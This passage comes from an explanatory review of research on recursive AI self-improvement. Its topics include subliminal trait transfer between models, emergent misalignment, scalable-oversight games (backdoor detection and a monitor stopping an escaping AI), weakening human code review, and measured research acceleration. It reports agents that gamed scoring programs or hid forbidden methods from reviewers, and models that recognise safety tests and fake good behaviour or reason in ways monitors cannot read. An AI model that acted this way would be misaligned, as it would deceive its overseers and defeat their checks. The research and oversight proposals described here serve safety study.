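A system's dispositions seem harder to control than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with two studies that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. The models in those studies were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents. They suggest that a model needs no such precise knowledge to be abusive, and may need examples of abuse to learn to avoid it.

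Training on much narrower data can also produce harmful dispositions. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it misaligned on unrelated subjects, and named the effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect in the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty then reduced the rate to between 21% and 24%.

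Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage from fine-tuning varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity beforehand partly predicted where it would appear. Developers might therefore be able to check for it in advance. The training data in these experiments is also bad in itself, if only in a narrow way, so a careful developer could look for such data and remove it.

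### Traits that pass between models

That remedy works only if harmful training data looks harmful. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception, which they named subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discarded any answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it for its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained another student on numbers from a model that hadn't been told to love an animal.

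The trait often passed from teacher to student. In a test with politicians instead of animals, a student of the Alibaba model Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the comparison student. A statistical test could barely distinguish the numbers generated by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones, so inspecting the data would not have revealed the trait. But the results varied greatly by animal and model. Students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect.

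Testing a student for the teacher's exact trait may also miss related traits it has picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can, for example, come to like a different colour from the one its teacher preferred.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one.

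Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect in a very small model when they trained all the parameters. They also paired teachers and students that differed in various ways. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and how large the gain typically was in those cases.

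| How teacher and student are related | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The earlier paper *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) held that teacher and student must begin training with the same parameters. Tang and colleagues show that this isn't strictly necessary, although transfer is far weaker without it. A company that uses one of its models to generate training data for a closely related model is most exposed. It would need to know which model produced the data and what that model was like, because it can't learn either by filtering content alone.

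### What happens over several generations

If a hidden trait survived every round of training, or grew, a small fault in one system could become a large one in its descendants. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down three chains of ten models, training each model only on number lists from the one before. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Two of the three chains started from teachers chosen because a large share of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain might pass on the preference less well.

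With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity had still shifted towards that of the owl-loving teachers. Testing behaviour in a single setting can therefore miss a trait that would appear in another.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied seven traits, including flattery and misalignment, in models that trained openly on their predecessors' answers. The traits mostly faded or held steady. When the models trained on free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Where traits did grow, the writing generally became less coherent.

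Traits grew reliably, and the models lost less coherence, when Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's and built each generation on the last. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly prevented the growth. Developers who let AI systems contribute to their successors' training could use such restarts as a safeguard, but they would lose whatever each generation had learned beyond the data it passed on.

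All of Vo and colleagues' chains, and most of Roe and colleagues', restarted from the same original model. People chose the traits, the data and the training method in every case, and they never aimed to make one generation more capable than the last. Nobody has yet tested premise 4 under RSI. To do so, researchers would withhold something from a system, have it help design several generations of more capable successors, and check each one for what was withheld.

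## Experiments on whether people can check automated AI research

Checking each AI-built successor for hidden faults is itself research. Premise 3 of the speed claim is that human oversight will not speed up as AI research does. Researchers cannot test this at the speed of an intelligence explosion, but they have measured how code review changes when AI greatly increases the amount of code, and how well experts and weaker AI systems judge the work of capable AI systems.

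### How automation could weaken oversight

The most obvious difficulty is that AI agents could write far more than people can read. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about 10^12 tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time can read about 10^8 words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. This estimate assumes very fast hardware that never pauses. But even if each agent produced only 500,000 tokens every eight hours, 10,000 agents working around the clock would write more than a hundred times as much as the thousand people could read.

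Supervisors don't need to read every word of the research, but somebody has to choose what they see. If an AI system writes the summaries, people's knowledge of the research depends on that system's judgement and honesty. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. They also warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. If the system that summarised the work had the same fault, people might never find out about the damage.

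People also lose skills they stop using. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process once its first few results turn out well. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

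### What happened to code review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in pull requests, the packages of code changes that developers submit for approval. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for the whole increase. The study estimated the gain from AI use at 46%, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

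The number of changes at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. People still reviewed more changes than before because the total had tripled, but the number that received no human review grew roughly ninefold.

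Quality barely changed on the available measures. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and after submitting an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This is good evidence that lighter human review did no sudden damage at an ordinary software company, but weaker evidence about AI research, where a fault in a training run may not show up as a bug. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

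Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects, which are closer to automated AI research, at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but the gap disappeared when every contributor was given equal weight. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or they may have had less to say because the code was cleaner or more repetitive.

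AI-written code can also take longer to review properly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code.

### Whether experts recognise bad research

A research paper can look finished and still be wrong, so checking one is harder than seeing whether a program runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

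They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as substantive findings, and stopped with more than half the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failings.

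The result is mildly encouraging for oversight. The human reviewers were confident in their judgements, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. However, the human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. They had also already spent months on the same questions, and each review took days. No company could find enough reviewers like these to check the output of thousands of agents, and more capable agents would make mistakes that are harder to see.

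### Weaker overseers against stronger systems

If people can't check everything, AI systems that they trust could check the ones that they don't. Methods for supervising a system more capable than its supervisor go by the name of scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied it by having language models play four games:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
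- In Debate, a judge tries to find the right answer by reading an argument between two models.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a hidden flaw in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. They compared each model's skill at the games with its general ability, and calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

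| Game | Calculated success of oversight | What greater general ability did |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Improved judges but not debaters |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Improved both sides, villagers more |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Improved both sides, attackers more |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Improved monitors but hardly the escaping AI |

These figures are estimates from lines fitted to the results, not observed win rates. In the Backdoor Code matches the models actually played, even the strongest attackers won barely more than 50% of the time against the weakest inspectors, so the 10% appears to depend on extending the trend. More capable attackers won more often because their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. The large differences between games are probably a better guide than any single percentage, since they suggest the design of the task matters a lot.

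The rates account for nested oversight, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Engels and colleagues' formula shows that the intermediate steps help only if the task gives the overseer an advantage. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both the overseer and the system it checks, and the task favours neither. An overseer facing a system 400 points stronger succeeds 9% of the time. With another system halfway between them, each of the two checks succeeds 24% of the time, but both have to succeed, so the overall chance falls to 6%. If the task instead favours the overseer by 400 points, a single check succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 58% of the time.

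An overseer can gain an advantage by reading the other system's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can search these for signs of cheating or deception. Lermen reviews evidence that this advantage is fragile. Models don't always write down what determines their answers, and the written steps reflect their reasoning less faithfully as models grow larger and more capable. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned that it was being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity detected such awareness in 29%. Monitors can therefore use probes as well as the text, but somebody still has to know what to probe for.

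OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and Chan and colleagues write that recent systems have become harder to oversee. An automated researcher could make oversight harder still, even without a harmful goal. Lermen notes that an AI system looking for efficiency might adopt experimental methods that let a model reason in internal numbers instead of words.

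### Why safety research could fall behind

AI could also speed up safety research, which might compensate for weaker human oversight, but Lermen expects automation to help capabilities research much more. Agents can try many changes and keep whatever raises the score on a hard programming problem, because a model can't fake the ability to solve it. Safety scores are less reliable because a model that recognises a safety test can fake good behaviour. Safety researchers also haven't settled some questions about their goals, such as what a system should do when two people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

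*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Charlie Griffin for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, attributes the difficulty to outcomes that are unsafe to test. A developer can check whether a new training method is faster by running it, but can't safely check whether a superhuman system would seize power by giving it a real opportunity to do so.

The contrast between the two kinds of research is less sharp than this suggests. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith points out that much alignment research (giving AI systems the aims their developers intend) looks like normal science, which people have evaluated well in the past. Capability research also needs judgement that scores can't provide. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test failed largely because they couldn't tell which evidence would settle a question or when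 to abandon an approach. If that weakness lasts, it will hold back automated capability research too.

### Automated safety research and its critics

The strongest evidence against the asymmetry comes from experiments in which AI agents improved safety methods. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic reported on agents that worked on training a strong model with answers from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents outperformed human researchers in a limited comparison. An automatic score measured their success.

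*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten known faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small model, trying them out and reading one another's results. The score combined three to five public tests, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The leading methods reduced all ten faults, even on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

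For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because each person's idea got one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150.

In their experiment closest to RSI, a weaker model helped train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. People had chosen the faults and the audit, so the experiment shows that AI can do much of the work towards a safety target, but not that it can choose the right one.

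AI systems also did most of the checking. One monitor approved the agents' code in advance, and another searched their records afterwards and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in some it tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. The true number could be higher, since the monitors could count only the cheating they recognised. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

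*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) had argued three months earlier that success on tasks with clear scores is a poor guide to the rest of safety research. The argument holds even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden aims. Somebody eventually has to judge how likely the next system is to be safe to use, and no test settles that. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are those that reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here the developer might release a dangerous system before anybody found the error.

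Sound studies can also add up to a false conclusion. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous aim in the next system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and misleads them all, the chance that all ten miss the aim is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect copies of one model to share more of their assumptions than human researchers do.

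Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research without clear measures. They also worry that safety could improve more slowly than capability, because some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Their results substantially weaken the asymmetry argument for faults that people already know how to measure, but not for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

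Conitzer objects to fully automating safety research, the plan's end point. Building the automated researcher would be the last safety work people do, and everything afterwards would depend on whether they got it right. He doubts that they would, since they can't yet describe the outcomes they need to prevent. He still thinks such a system would be better than nothing if RSI went ahead anyway.

Developers could avoid a single irreversible hand-over by giving AI a larger share of the work with each generation while keeping the power to stop. That power is useful only while people understand what they are approving. Conitzer compares people in this position to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If the judge always defers to the program, the judge has in effect handed over the decision, despite never having chosen to do so.

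### Measuring whether people still understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to detect this kind of gradual hand-over. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people would have to explain, in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, how it works, why they made the main choices and what the results mean, without using AI to produce their answers. Different people could answer different questions, but someone would have to understand each important aspect. If nobody understood one of them, the company would pause every release that depended on the work until someone did.

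The audits need not cover every project. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues had not piloted the method when they proposed it, and they acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for access might hesitate to fail it. Staff also wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because no one in the industry understands this, so a team could pass and still have built a misaligned system.

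Tests with planted faults would measure oversight more directly. A developer could instruct an AI system to sabotage some experiments, then count how many the developer's usual review catches. Bodkin and colleagues credit this idea to earlier work on "oversight red-teaming". Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. A detection rate that held steady over several generations, while the volume of research grew and more capable systems planted the faults, would be strong evidence against premise 3. Steady results in comprehension audits would show that people were keeping up, and not only their AI tools.

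People would also have to find the faults before the next system arrived, and in the earlier example the three-month reviews eventually took too long for that.

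## Laboratory measurements and surveys: how far AI research is automated

Whether reviewers run out of time depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Frontier developers publish several figures on this, but most measure how much work AI does, not how much sooner a better model arrives. The companies also don't follow a common standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, reports that no leading company systematically discloses what share of its research AI does, how much compute AI-directed experiments use, or how much ideas from AI improve its models.

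### Code, tasks and agent hours

The best-known figure is the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into production, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that engineers were also merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In an internal survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic collected all these figures itself and says they probably overstate the real gain.

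They are also weak evidence of how much human work AI has replaced. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. Claude may therefore have added a lot of code while replacing little that people would otherwise have written. Some of the extra code presumably runs experiments that nobody would have had time for, and some of it may have little value.

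In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that covers research as well as engineering. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work of developing its models, up from less than 1% in February. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), this means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The figure is more informative than the share of code because it concerns whole tasks, but Anthropic used its own models to judge who led each one. A task can also count as led by Claude even if a person chose it and decided what to do with the result.

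OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". The Rundown AI describes this as a system that handles well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that last several days. OpenAI's target for a fully automated researcher is still March 2028. The company also reported that agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days per researcher per day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI had not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but available compute had grown too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

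OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finish a task on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

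Two months earlier, the technology writer Ramez Naam had seen no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. The November figures are evidence against his reading, but not decisive. A Russian-language summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rate would overstate the agents' improvement if staff handed over more easy tasks, and understate it if they handed over harder ones.

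According to the same summary, agents' running time grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, but model progress sped up far less. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. On OpenAI's internal version, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI puts the gain since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The first rate is about 17% higher, though some of the difference may come from comparing two versions of the index. OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models, although one said an agent had suggested important ones.

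Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on the company's risk scale. This rating is a judgement about what the model could do for research and doesn't measure how much faster research has become.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes the method. Researchers time human professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In the six years before the paper, the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months, and it has grown faster since.

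A 50% success rate is a low standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If a project consists of four tasks that an agent completes half the time, and nobody checks its work, all four will succeed in only about 6% of attempts. A person who spots each failure and orders another try can still get a lot of useful work from the same agent. Agents with long horizons may therefore still need supervisors.

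The measure has also reached its upper limit. To find the length at which an agent begins to fail, METR needs tasks that are too long for it, and these are expensive to prepare because people have to do them first. By May 2026, METR could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it considered any higher measurement unreliable with its existing tasks. This lower bound doesn't show whether the trend has since sped up or slowed down.

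Cheating makes the measurements even harder to interpret. Some agents pass a test by exploiting the program that scores it, as a few did in Chen and colleagues' safety experiments. If METR counts such a pass as a success, it credits the agent with work the agent didn't do, but if it counts the pass as a failure, it may underrate an agent that could have done the task without cheating.

Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would leave out a large part of research, because test tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, while researchers often have to work out what the problem is.

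### How much automation can bring a small speed-up

A company can automate most of its work and still not go much faster, because the remaining work takes as long as before. Suppose that AI makes a share f of a project's working time s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. The table gives the result for several values.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes twice as fast | That share goes ten times as fast | That share takes no time |
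|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

If the tasks that Claude "leads" made up 26% of Anthropic's working time and now took no time at all, the company would be only 1.35 times as fast. But a small speed-up today is weak evidence about the future. As the last column shows, going from 80% to 95% automation raises the limit on the speed-up from 5 times to 20 times, so most of the acceleration may come late, when AI takes over the last few kinds of work.

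The formula assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, but in practice a team will do more of whatever has become easier, such as small experiments, and gain something from it. The formula also shows that AI can have a large effect without full automation. METR (2026) made this point in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, arguing that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

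### An outside assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

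METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

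If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Mowshowitz recalls that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Because the estimate is so close to two, whether AI alone has doubled the pace depends on how much of the increase is attributed to it, which is largely a matter of judgement.

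Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later acceleration look greater than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

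METR mentions other possible sources of error, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on such tasks. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up given earlier in the technical card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that the public can't use.

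Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR on the most important measurement in this field. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had also seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration rather than exaggerating it.

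Employees' estimates are far higher than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They could still be honest, since staff might do half their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, which the formula above turns into an overall speed-up of 1.85.

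The wording of a question also affects the answer. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much faster AI made people's tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. People who use AI for tasks that were hardly worth doing before will report a large gain in speed and a smaller one in value. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the first answer implies that 60% of the team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

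Even a true doubling would not settle whether progress will keep accelerating. In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining. Suppose, for example, that each gain in AI speeds up research just enough to bring a further gain half as large. An initial gain of 10% would lead to another 5%, then 2.5% and so on, but the total would never exceed 20%. AI would be accelerating AI research, but continued progress would still depend on new gains from people and hardware.

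METR's result is compatible with either a loop of this kind or a stronger one, because Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. A second doubling of the pace by late 2027, without a matching increase in staff or compute, would be much better evidence for premise 2 than the first doubling.

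### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI.

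Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The sample was not random, and people who already thought the subject important were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. The share who were worried, 20 out of 25, is therefore not an estimate for AI researchers in general, and the researchers don't present it as one. They did look for people who disagreed, which makes the interviews more useful as a collection of reasons.

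Those reasons differed by employer. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company participants said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics have incentives too, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Researchers who are convinced that automation is coming also tend to move to the companies, so the two groups would differ even if working at a company changed nobody's mind.

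Definitions also affect the answers. Field and colleagues told participants that an intelligence explosion eventually sustains itself without human intervention, but they defined automated research much more loosely, to cover any AI system able to contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models. Systems in use today arguably meet that definition. A participant could therefore regard automated research as close and an intelligence explosion as remote without contradiction.

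AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, describes the explosion differently. It presents the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback will make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years, and asks respondents how likely this argument is to be broadly correct. The 2023 survey drew 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and about half of those who received this question gave the argument at least an even chance. This sample is much broader than Field and colleagues', but the question assumes premise 1, so a researcher who doubts that AI will ever do nearly all the research can still answer "likely".

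In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from a panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record of prediction, in 2047. The institute's definition required an AI system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so these dates do not necessarily contradict the shorter timelines that companies give. RSI requires AI to be good at only one occupation, AI research, which could be automated long before law or teaching.

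### A sceptical case, a year later

El Louadi (2025) made the broadest empirical objection to the speed claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, just before the measurements began to change. He argued that sixty years after Good's essay there were "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described. Experiments in self-improvement had brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, he wrote, and people had conceived every major advance in AI model design. Performance had risen smoothly with compute, and each improvement was costing more. He concluded that people and money were driving progress, and that fear of superintelligence distracted the public from job losses, surveillance and the power of a few companies.

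Some of this evidence was weak from the start. El Louadi's chart of steady progress shows performance calculated from the growth in computing power using a known scaling law, not measured in tests, so the line would have been smooth however much AI was contributing. He also compared rising investment with shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

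METR's assessment suggests that El Louadi's claim that nothing had accelerated is out of date for at least one company. If METR is right that training compute doesn't explain the change, that also weakens his view that developers make progress simply by using more resources. His remark about the origin of ideas has held up better, given what OpenAI's specialists said about their latest models. So has his central observation about autonomy, since Sarma and colleagues found in October 2026 that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. People were still choosing the direction of research during the acceleration that METR measured. El Louadi did not count this arrangement as recursive self-improvement, whereas Chan and colleagues treat it as the early stage.

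## Incidents in 2026: AI agents that left their test environments

Nobody has yet had to contain a system that improves itself. But in 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and organisations during security tests, so the containment claim no longer depends on theory and laboratory experiments alone. The incidents have three possible explanations:
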